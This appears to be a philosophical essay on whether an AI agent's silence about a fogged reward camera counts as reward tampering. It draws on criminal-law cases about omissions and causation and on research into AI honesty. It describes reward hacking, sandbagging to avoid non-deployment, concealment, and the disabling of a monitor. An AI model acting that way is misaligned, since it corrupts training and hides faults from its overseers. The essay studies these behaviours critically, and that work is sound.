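Without a threshold, almost everything an agent does would create a duty, since most acts affect its sensors slightly. A moving robot warms the air and stirs up dust. Every command a coding agent runs uses memory and disk space, which makes it slightly more likely that the grader will crash and record a pass. The passer-by who opened the door let in some damp air. If such small effects are enough, nearly everyone near the hall has a duty to report the fog, and the selection problem returns.

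One can exclude some contributions without choosing a number. Babcock cites a US appeal court that counts an act as a cause only if the harm wouldn't have happened without it and the act made the harm more likely. The court imagined an assault victim who has to move to a nursing home and dies there in a fire. She wouldn't have been there without the assault, but she was in no greater danger of fire than at home, so the assault doesn't count as a cause of her death. Similarly, suppose the robot parks by the east wall, and a visitor who stops to look at it breathes on the lens. If visitors are just as likely to breathe on the lens wherever the robot parks, parking there gave the robot no duty.

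Many acts raise the risk only a little, and *Evans* doesn't settle how much someone must contribute to have a duty. Any exact figure would be somewhat arbitrary. For a duty to send one message, half the risk seems a reasonable starting point, because above that the robot more likely than not caused the fog. A duty to close the hall for a day would need a stronger connection.

### When the case is really one of tampering

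The robot might have chosen steam innocently, carelessly or deliberately. If steam had never fogged a lens before and the manual didn't mention fogging, the choice was innocent. If the robot had records of 30 foggings in 100 steam shifts and didn't check them, it was careless. In both cases, the robot has the same duty once it notices the fog, but if it was careless, it can also be criticized for the first 7 units of false reward.

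If the robot used steam in order to fog the lens, it altered the camera's input to raise its reward. That is tampering by a positive act, whether or not the robot had a duty to maintain or report the channel. Its later silence is part of the same plan and adds little to the tampering, much as an arsonist's failure to call the fire brigade adds little to the charge of arson.

It is harder to classify a robot that knows about the risk and uses steam anyway. It may have a good reason, such as grease that the brushes can't remove. But suppose that steam cleans no better than brushes, so that the true reward is 3 either way, and fog turns it into 10 for that shift:

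expected observed reward with brushes = 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 10 = 3.14

expected observed reward with steam = 0.70 × 3 + 0.30 × 10 = 5.10

Steam scores 1.96 more per shift, all of it from fog. A robot that learns from its scores will therefore come to favour steam, even if it has no representation of the camera and nothing we would call a plan. Training would have selected the habit because it corrupts the reward. That looks more like tampering than an accident, though it is much less clear that the robot deserves blame.

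One could test for this by having the owner arrange for fog to lower the robot's score instead of raising it. The robot would need time to learn about the change, or some other way of knowing about it. If it uses steam on 80% of nights when fog raises its score, but on 10% when fog lowers it, then it is using steam for the fog. If the figure stays at 80%, it probably has some other reason.

If the robot repeats conduct that innocently caused an accident, any further harm can also count as the result of an act. The leather-spray court treated ten injuries as the result of acts, because they came from cans that the firms had made or sold after the meeting in May 1981. The other 32 came from cans already in the shops, so the court treated the managers' failure to recall them as an omission. By the same reasoning, if the robot finds fog on Monday night and leaves it there, that is an omission.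 If it uses steam again on Tuesday, knowing what happened on Monday, any new fog is the result of an act.

It is sometimes unclear whether someone is acting or merely failing to act. Ziff cites the case of Fagan, who accidentally stopped his car on a policeman's foot and was slow to move it when he found out. Two of three judges thought that keeping the car there was a continuing act, and therefore an assault. The third thought Fagan had merely let it stay. If the robot accidentally parks in front of the camera and stays there after noticing, that could also be described either way. But as in *Miller*, the description matters little, because the robot should move in either case.

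### Copies, new versions and restarts

Unlike most people who create a danger, the robot that used steam on Monday may not be quite the same agent when it finds the fog on Tuesday. Its developer may have restarted it without its memory, copied it or retrained it overnight.

A restart is the simplest case. The machine and the model are the same, but the robot doesn't remember the steam. Hefendehl gives the example of a man who is too drunk to be criminally responsible when he knocks someone down. He falls asleep beside his victim, wakes up sober, realises what has happened and leaves him to die. Most German authorities say that he had a duty to help, though only once he realised what had happened, even though he wasn't answerable for the blow. If the robot keeps a log with the entry "Monday: steam", it can find out what happened too, and by the standard in *Evans* it ought to know. If its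 developer gave it no log, its silence about its own part is excusable, though it may still have other reasons to report the fog.

When a robot is copied, it can be unclear whose conduct the earlier conduct was. If the developer copied the robot's model and memory on Tuesday, after Monday's steam cleaning, both copies have that cleaning in their past, and it would be arbitrary to say that only one inherits the duty. If the developer made the copy on Sunday and it spent Monday in another building, it didn't fog anything. It would probably have chosen steam in the same situation, but being disposed to create a danger isn't enough to give it the duty. Running the same model doesn't give one robot the other's duties, just as being Carly's half-sister didn't by itself give Evans a duty.

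Suppose instead that the developer retrains the model on Tuesday and installs the new version in the same robot. The leather-spray court held that a newcomer to a firm normally takes over the predecessor's duty along with the job, while someone who has left has to do only what an outsider still can. It was responding to a critic who had argued that duties from prior conduct lead to absurd results in firms, since a new manager would have none and a retired one would keep his forever. On this approach, the new version should report the fog if it has taken over the cleaning and can see the log. The old version is no longer running, so it can't do anything.

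That result is sensible, but it changes the source of the duty. The new manager has a duty because he accepted a position, and the new version has one because somebody gave it the old version's work. A duty passed from one version to the next therefore depends on a role again. How much this matters depends on the size of the change. After a small nightly update, it would be pedantic to deny that the same robot used the steam, but after a complete replacement it would be odd to insist on it. There may be no exact point between the two where one agent becomes another.

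Many copies of an agent may also create a danger together. Suppose that 20 robots steam-clean the same large hall, and the maker recalls the cameras only if most of them report fog. Each robot could say that its own report would have changed nothing. Similarly, none of the spray company's managers could order a recall alone. The court held that each still had to do whatever he could to bring about a recall, and that he couldn't escape liability by showing that the others would have outvoted him.

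The developer's conduct is easier to trace than any copy's, since the developer built a robot that uses steam near cameras, put it in the hall and chose when to copy, retrain or restart it. The developer probably also hears about fogged lenses from many halls, just as the spray company collected reports from customers who knew nothing of each other. The court thought this overview was one reason the company was in a different position from any outsider. So even if the robot's duty does not pass from one version to the next, the developer's own duty remains.

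### What doesn't depend on anyone's say-so

Prior conduct is the source of duty that depends least on what people have declared. A designer can leave fault reports out of a specification, an owner can define a cleaning robot's role narrowly, and a manager can tell it to ignore the camera, but none of this changes whether the robot fogged the lens. The owner can test whether steam causes fog by having the robot clean with brushes on some nights and steam on others, then counting how often the lens fogs with each. Prior conduct therefore looks like the most promising source to anyone who worries that duty-based blame is circular.

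Someone still has to decide which comparison is fair. The figure of 28 points compares steam with brushes. If the realistic alternative was a hot-water mop that fogs the lens in 25% of shifts, steam added only 5 points and explains about 17% of the fogging. The danger of false scores is not purely a matter of fact either. A burning mattress threatens a house whatever anybody thinks of it, but a false 10 does damage only if someone trains on it, pays for it or relies on it in some other way.

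The principle also has to apply to the robot. English, German and Swiss law all contain some version of it, which suggests that it doesn't depend on one legislature's preferences, but they all apply it to people. A simple machine that fogs a lens is surely just faulty equipment, and the duty to deal with the fog belongs to its owner. It is less convincing to say the same of an agent that compared several ways of cleaning, had records of what each does to the lens, and chose steam.

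## Is it circular to blame the agent on the strength of a duty?

Suppose the owner of the hall blames the robot for four shifts of false scores because its silence caused them. When asked why the robot's silence was a cause and the passer-by's wasn't, the owner says the robot was supposed to report the fog. A critic may suspect that the owner had already decided to blame the robot, and that the claims about cause and duty only restate that decision.

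Blaming the agent for breaching a duty is open to four objections. First, blame is supposed to depend on what the agent caused, but deciding what it caused seems to require a judgment close to blame. Second, designers define both what counts as corruption and what the agent should do about it, so a finding of tampering may only restate their wishes. Third, designers could shift blame from the company to the machine by writing very broad duties or inventing duties after the event. Fourth, if an agent learns from reward to report broken channels, it can also learn not to report them from the rewards a broken channel delivers.

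### Fault inside the word "causes"

An English case illustrates the complaint about causation. Hughes was driving safely when he rounded a corner and a car on the wrong side of the road hit him head-on. He couldn't have avoided the collision, in which the other driver died. But he had no licence or insurance (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2013), and prosecutors charged him with causing death by driving while uninsured. The trial judge ruled that he had not caused the death. The Court of Appeal disagreed, reasoning that it was enough that an uninsured driver's car had been involved in a fatal collision.

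In *R v Hughes* (2013), the UK Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge. It held that a driver causes a death in this sense only if something in how they control the car is at least slightly faulty and contributes more than minimally to the death. Driving a little over the speed limit might be enough, according to the court's *Press Summary of R v Hughes* (2013).

The result is easy to sympathise with, since the Court of Appeal would have made Hughes a criminal killer for being in the wrong place without insurance. But if "he caused the death" already means that he was partly at fault, it can't be an independent reason for finding him at fault. Simester (2017), in *Causation in (Criminal) Law*, quotes D.M. Clarke's worry that it would then be a "mere tautology" to hold people liable for an injury because they caused it. Simester thinks the Supreme Court strained to quash the conviction.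 The offence had no fault requirement of its own, so the judges read one into the word "causes". In his view, the law should recognise an ordinary physical kind of causation that involves no fault, as when an earthquake brings down a building.

Calling something "reward tampering" can be circular in the same way when the term means corruption attributable to the agent. If we attribute the false scores to the robot only because we think it behaved badly, we can't then use that attribution as a reason to criticise it.

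### Why a duty is not yet blame

Duty-based accounts avoid circularity if they build duty, rather than blame, into causation. Fearnley (2023), in *What Would Have Been and What Should Have Been*, argues that causal and moral facts partly depend on each other. She thinks this isn't circular, because breaking a norm is different from being responsible for what follows. Suppose a friend promises to feed your fish while you are away, but you give her the wrong dates and the fish die. She has broken her promise, and on a norm-based account her not feeding them caused their death, but she isn't responsible for it because the mistake was yours.

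Fearnley makes the same point about the professor who took the receptionist's last pen. If the professor had just joined the department and couldn't have been expected to know the rule, she would still have broken it and caused the problem, but she wouldn't be responsible for it. So we can use norms to identify causes, and causes to assign responsibility, without assuming responsibility at the start. The objection that McGrath's proposal explains causation by causation also fails, because she never claimed to reduce causation to anything else.

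Calling the robot's silence a cause adds something to the claim that it breached a duty, because it implies that a report would have helped. A breach may make no difference to the scores. When the network is down, a robot that doesn't report the fog breaches its duty, but its report would never have arrived. Whether the robot noticed the fog is a separate question.

| Had a duty to report? | Would a report have helped? | Noticed the fog? | Verdict on McGrath's account |
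|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The silence is a cause, and blame is possible |
| Yes | Yes | No | The silence is a cause, but there may be nothing to blame |
| Yes | No | Yes | Not a cause, though one can criticise the robot for not trying |
| No | Yes | Yes | Not a cause |

Not all the rows that begin with "Yes" end in blame, so the duty doesn't already assume blame, and the reasoning isn't circular in the way the critic suspects. It can still become circular if someone works out the duty from the damage.

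### The independence test

For any supposed duty, we should ask whether we can establish it without first deciding that the agent caused the corruption. One way to apply this independence test is to give an assessor only documents from before the lens fogged, such as the robot's specification, its assignment to the hall and its orders, and ask what the robot was supposed to do if it noticed fog on the lens. We don't show the assessor that week's scores or say whether anybody complained, because people who know that something went wrong are tempted to think that somebody must have had a duty to stop it.

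A written specification passes easily if it says the robot should send a message whenever the brushes and the camera disagree. An unwritten intention passes only if there is evidence of it from before the fog, such as the extra money the designer spent on the brushes.

A role passes the test if the owner had put the robot in charge of the camera. The test is harder to apply to a robot that is only a cleaner, because the old documents may not show whether its job is to clean the floor or to clean it in a way its owner can check. The owner could ask 20 technicians who have never heard of the case which description is right. If 18 choose the second, the duty is reasonably independent of this fog. If they split 10 to 10, the role doesn't establish whether the robot had the duty, and the owner shouldn't use the false scores to decide.

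Basing the duty on an express order to report sensor faults is not circular. For an implied duty, the assessor needs to know whether the owner would have wanted to hear about the fog. A record that the owner used the scores to train the robot every month is good evidence that they would have, and it doesn't depend on what the robot later did.

Blaming the robot on the strength of a duty that comes from its prior conduct is not circular, though it can seem so. To establish the duty, we first have to decide that the robot's steam fogged the lens and produced the false scores, which means deciding that the robot caused the corruption. But that judgment is about an act, releasing the steam, and we can make it without assuming a duty or assuming that the robot's later silence was a cause.

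But if the steam fogged the lens for all five shifts, the robot caused all 35 units of false reward whether or not it had a duty. As in Miller's case, the duty helps explain why we can blame the robot for what a prompt report would have prevented, but it isn't needed to connect the robot with the false scores. Basing the duty on prior conduct therefore avoids circularity largely because the robot's earlier act already caused the false reward, so this approach doesn't help with a robot that merely found the lens fogged.

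Passing the test doesn't make a duty fair. Fearnley imagines a place where people expect women, but not men, to do the housework. If a woman and a man both leave the same house untidy, then on a norm-based account only the woman's omission causes the mess. Anyone could establish that this norm existed before the mess, so it passes the independence test, but the verdict is clearly wrong. For this reason, Fearnley decides whether an omission makes someone answerable for an outcome by looking at how stable the connection between the two is when circumstances vary. She doesn't use norms to decide this, although she thinks they help determine causal facts.

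### When any standard will do

A related difficulty is that McGrath's account needs only one standard in force, while there are many standards and they often conflict. She writes that a lobster is supposed to be at the bottom of the ocean by the standards of biology, but in the tank by those of the fish shop. In another of her examples, Larry, a habitual liar, tells the truth about his age for once on his birthday. His not lying causes a friend to put a forty-first candle on the cake, because he was supposed to lie by the standard of his own habits.

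In the hall, this means that a robot that has always ignored fog can be a cause of the technician's overtime on the one night it doesn't ignore it. That may be harmless as a remark about causes, but it makes it very easy to find a standard against someone. Suppose that ten unrelated standards apply to each party, and that each has a one in five chance of calling for an act that would have stopped the false scores. The chance that at least one of them does is

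1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

so nearly every party's omission would count as a cause.

Hughes's case shows how this can produce a bad verdict. The law required him to stay off the road because he was uninsured, and if he had, the other car wouldn't have hit his. On McGrath's account, Hughes's failure to stay off the road therefore seems to count as a cause of the death, and a prosecutor could use that to reach the result that the Supreme Court rejected.

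German law handles this problem in cases on prior conduct by requiring that the broken rule exist to prevent the kind of harm that followed. The insurance rule exists so that victims get compensation, and doesn't make head-on collisions less likely. Suppose the robot had to return to its dock by midnight to save electricity but was late, and that the warmth of its motor would have cleared the lens if it had returned on time. Its lateness is a cause of the false scores by McGrath's standard, but blaming the robot for them would be unreasonable, since nobody made the rule to protect the camera.

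It also helps to say which standard a verdict uses. Whittle (2017), in *Responsibility in Context*, defends the view that the truth of a causal claim varies with context. In one of her examples, a patient needs at least 100 mg of a drug to survive and receives exactly that. The dose caused the patient's survival compared with no drug, but made no difference compared with 200 mg. Similarly, one can say that the robot's silence was a cause compared with what the reporting rule required. Naming the standard stops verdicts from contradicting each other but doesn't reduce their number, so anyone assigning blame also has to defend the choice of standard.

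### Whether the verdict only repeats the design

The complaint about designers is that true reward, by definition, and a duty in the robot's specification both depend on what the designers intended. If so, "the robot tampered by staying silent" may seem to mean only that the designers didn't get what they wanted.

But they wanted both that the camera measure dirt and that the robot report when it didn't, and they could easily have wanted one without the other. Wanting the camera to measure dirt makes the true reward 3, but it doesn't make the robot responsible for reporting the error when the camera shows 10. Many people who install cameras don't give anyone that job. The design also can't determine that the lens fogged, that the robot noticed, or that a technician would have come. Similarly, the maker of Kathy's alarm clock decided when it should ring, but not that it would fail to ring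 and make her late.

The complaint is partly right, because identical behaviour can get different verdicts. Suppose two companies use the same model in identical robots. Both robots notice fog and stay silent, but only one company wrote a rule about reporting. On a duty-based account, if no other source creates a duty, only the robot covered by the rule has caused any false reward. This verdict makes sense to someone who wants to know which robot failed to do its job, but it would mislead a buyer who wants to know which robot is more likely to leave its owner with false scores.

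Counting only silences that breach a duty would also reward companies for writing fewer duties. Suppose the first company improves its robot until it ignores only 40 faults in 100, while the second company's robot ignores 90 but has no duty to report them. The better robot would be counted as having 40 breaches and the worse one as having none. A comparison between models should therefore count all silences, and consider duty only when somebody wants to assign blame.

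### Duties written to shift blame

The independence test rules out duties that a company makes up afterwards, but not a broad duty published in advance. A company might write, "The robot shall prevent all errors in its reward." An assessor could establish this duty without knowing anything about the fog.

One reply is that a sentence like this doesn't create much of a duty, because no robot could comply with it and the company can't have had good reason to think one could. If the company had seriously wanted the robot to catch camera faults, it would have given it a second sensor and someone to report them to, and tested whether the robot used them. If it did none of this, the sentence is better evidence of what its lawyers wanted than of the robot's purpose.

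Another reply is that giving the robot a duty doesn't remove anyone else's. If the developer was supposed to provide a check on the camera, its failure to do so is a cause of the false scores, whatever the robot's duty was. People seem to judge this way too. In the experiment with the unoiled machine, making Kate the backup hardly changed how many participants called Janet's omission a cause. A written duty may even count against the company, because telling the robot to report fog makes it hard to claim that the company never considered fog.

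Simester takes a similar view of omissions in criminal law. Stark (2025), in *Omissions, Non-Interventions and Causation*, tests this view on an invented case. An attacker slashes a man with a knife, and the wound becomes infected. The doctor in charge, who is the victim's sworn enemy, refuses to treat him, and the victim dies. On Simester's account, both the attacker and the doctor caused the death, and the doctor's omission can't relieve the attacker of causal responsibility. By the same reasoning, a vandal who fogs the lens is still causally responsible even if the robot fails to report it.

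Stark isn't convinced that omissions can never have this effect. He prefers the more familiar approach, in which a court first finds that someone's conduct made a difference and then asks whether a later event should defeat that finding. If he is right, a company that wants to blame its robot has an argument, but it would be a weak one because the company built the robot whose failure it wants to use as an excuse.

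### When the broken channel does the training

The remaining complaint is about a circle in training, not in reasoning. Because of the fog, the robot is rewarded for keeping quiet, but this doesn't cancel its duty to report. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five language models on puzzles, such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, in which cheating was possible. The models sometimes cheated even when the prompt explicitly forbade it. The rule still applied in those games, whatever the models' training had inclined them to do. But a duty is of little use to the owner if training keeps making the robot less likely to follow it.

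OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by rewarding honesty separately. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. When asked, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

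OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model had a 4.4% chance of breaking an instruction and then not confessing to it. That figure seems to combine how often the model misbehaved with how often it then failed to confess. If it misbehaved in half of all runs, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of its misbehaviour, but if it misbehaved in only a fifth of them, it would have failed to confess to 22%. OpenAI says almost all of these failures came from real confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous.

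The most relevant experiment deliberately used a faulty reward. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, such as a chef's letter that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was a weaker model that was bad at counting. The model being trained learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge often accepted this. As training went on, the weak judge scored the answers higher, while a stronger judge scored them lower. The same weak judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest, until the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had failed.

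*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by saying that honesty is the easiest way to earn the confession reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the judge. Tricking the judge earns more reward on average. In the confession, a lie might also succeed half the time, but an honest admission is easy to write and check because the model can show exactly how it cheated. As long as the judge accepts honest admissions more than half the time, confessing honestly earns more reward on average than lying.

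Their follow-up used a somewhat improved version of the training and compared confessions before and after it. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, it became much more likely to name the misbehaviour and admit that it had broken an instruction as a result. The exception was a test of sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), in which the model had read that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted to giving wrong answers without saying that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues describe most of these as borderline cases, but a developer would want to know the reason the model left out.

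A commenter in *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubts that the explanation will hold for long. An admission is easy to check, but a claim that "this is fine" is as hard to check as the original work. A model that can predict which false reassurances the judge will accept has no particular reason to be honest. The experiment doesn't rule this out, since the cheating there was crude and easy to point out.

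Confessions would help with the robot in the hall only if it already had a duty, because a confession covers whether the model followed its instructions. If the robot was told only to sweep, and it swept, it can honestly say it has nothing to confess. If it was also supposed to report faults, it should confess that it didn't. Barak and colleagues concede that a model may answer honestly when people ask it a question but not confess to things they didn't think to ask about.

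The two rewards are also less separate in the hall. OpenAI's model keeps its reward for the answer it has already given, but if the robot confesses after the first shift and a technician cleans the lens, it earns less on every later shift. A robot trained to maximise its total over the week would lose 28 points by confessing, even though it would keep the points it had already earned. To avoid training it to stay silent, the developer would have to keep the effects of the repair out of its training, perhaps by starting a separate training run after each confession.

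A separate reward is a second reward channel, which can also break. The weak judge could recognise an admission even though it couldn't count. A judge that gave every confession full marks would teach the model nothing, and one that scored short confessions higher might teach it to leave things out. Since no agent can in general detect corruption from a corrupted signal alone, somebody has to check some of the confessions by other means. OpenAI presents the method as a proof of concept, and models have continued to hide things since. Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that the company disclosed six cases of models concealing mistakes or making up data in September 2026.

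### Blame without causation

The trouble about duties and causes would disappear if we stopped saying that the robot's silence caused anything. We could say instead that the fog caused the false scores, and that the robot is to blame for some of them because it was supposed to report the fog and a report would have helped. Blame would then depend on duties, as we should expect.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore holds a view of this kind. According to Stark, Moore thinks that causation is a physical relation, roughly the release and absorption of energy, and that an omission is "literally nothing at all". When a court asks whether the victim would have lived if the accused had acted, Moore thinks it is asking whether the outcome depended on the omission, not whether the omission caused it. He thinks this dependence can itself matter to responsibility.

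The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer, in *Disconnection and Responsibility* (2012), objects that Moore's view excludes far too much. A bullet through the heart kills by stopping the blood supply, so the brain dies from an absence of oxygen. If absences can't be causes or effects, the person who fired the gun didn't cause the death. Simester's own example of direct physical causation is a bullet that pierces a heart, so the objection is a problem for anyone who thinks the clearest killings involve an unbroken physical chain.

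Simester tries to keep omissions within causation without treating them as physical. He describes direct causation, where each event physically brings about the next, and indirect causation, which links separate physical chains. In a New Zealand case, for example, a man left a woman unconscious below the tide line and she drowned. He didn't cause the tide to come in, but he could have foreseen it. Omissions are a third kind of causation. They matter because they fail to interrupt a chain already under way. On this account, the robot's silence is causally significant because it let the fog keep producing false scores.

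Stark objects that this doesn't explain why omissions should count as causation at all. Simester says that omissions can't be links in a direct causal chain, and indirect causation is made of direct chains, so omissions seem to fall outside both. Stark asks why they shouldn't be treated as a separate ground of responsibility, as Moore treats them. He doesn't think everyday speech settles the question. If he stopped feeding his cat, people would say that he had caused its malnutrition, but they may only mean that he is answerable for it. He points out that his duty to feed the cat doesn't alter the physical universe.

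Stark nevertheless ends up closer to Simester than to Moore. He thinks that some failures to intervene must count as causes if causation is to be of any use in criminal law, and that Simester should therefore include them among his direct and indirect causes. That seems right for cases like the bullet. But, as with the revolvers, it doesn't follow that a robot's silence about fog it did nothing to produce counts as a cause.

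Sartorio (2004), in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, accepts that omissions can be causes, but argues that responsibility doesn't require one's own act or omission to be a cause. Two workers at a chemical plant each have a button, and both must press at the same moment to prevent an explosion. Each decides to keep reading a magazine instead, and the plant blows up. Sartorio thinks both are responsible, since it would be strange if each could escape responsibility because the other had behaved just as badly.

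Yet she denies that either worker's omission caused the explosion. In a second version, a machine controls the other button and jams, so the remaining worker's failure to press made no difference. If we called that failure a cause because pressing would have worked had the machine not jammed, we would also have to say that a bystander who doesn't attempt a rescue causes a drowning even when sharks would have stopped any rescue. We might even have to say that every omission causes everything that follows it. A worker's causal powers can't depend on whether a person or a machine is in the next room, so the omission in the original version wasn't a cause either.

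Sartorio suggests that the two workers' failure to press both buttons together caused the explosion. Each worker is responsible for the explosion because each is responsible for that joint failure. Her general principle is that people are responsible for an outcome only if they are responsible for something that caused it, but that cause need not be their own act or omission.

In a version of this case set in the hall, the robot sends no report and the technician has stopped reading messages. Under Halpern and Hitchcock's method, both omissions are causes. On Sartorio's view, neither is a cause, but the false scores came from the combined failure to report and repair. If the robot can be responsible at all, it shares responsibility with the technician. On both views, the technician's neglect doesn't excuse the robot.

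If the technician were replaced by an AI agent that had stopped reading fault reports, the robot would share the responsibility with that agent if the agent is like a worker, but would only be responsible for not trying if the agent is like a jammed machine. So whether we can blame one AI agent for the false scores could depend on what we think of another. Whittle doubts that this distinction should matter so much. A bystander who does nothing can still be responsible for a drowning if there was only a slight chance that an old, well-fed shark would have stopped the rescue, even though the shark is a natural obstacle. She thinks the likelihood that the rescue would fail is more important, and she keeps causation as a condition of responsibility by letting causal claims vary with what we hold fixed. In the robot's case, we would ask how likely it was that the second agent would have read a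 report.

Blame still depends on a duty. Sartorio's workers are in charge of preventing accidents, and both know what they are supposed to do. Otherwise, they would be no more responsible for their joint failure than anyone else who could have reached the buttons. Giving up the causal claim removes the apparent circularity, but we still have to explain where the robot's duty comes from.

### What would become of "tampering"

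If silence isn't a cause, the robot that leaves the fog alone hasn't tampered with anything. We could keep "tampering" for acts that interfere with the reward channel and call the silence a breach of a duty to report, which would often be clearer. A developer who hears that an agent tampered may waste time searching the logs for an act that never happened.

One drawback is that we could infer less from a low rate of tampering. Suppose that 100 of the robot's scores are corrupted over a year, 5 because it fogged the lens and 95 because it didn't report fog it found. Its record would list only 5 cases of tampering. If its developer trains it only to avoid tampering, it could learn to wait for fog instead of making it, and its owner would be no better off. The developer would have to measure and train against both kinds of conduct.

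Moore's reason for excluding omissions would also exclude some acts of tampering. Imagine a robot that unplugs an alarm that would have told the technician about the fog. This act affects the scores only by removing something that would have corrected them, and no energy passes from the robot to the camera. If causation requires a physical connection, this robot didn't cause the false scores any more than the silent one did. Yet disabling a monitor, as one of OpenAI's agents did in 2026, is among the clearest examples of tampering. A definition that leaves out silence therefore shouldn't do so by requiring a physical connection. It could instead say that an agent tampers when it acts to alter the channel or to disable whatever would have corrected it. A separate duty could then cover the agent that does neither and says nothing.
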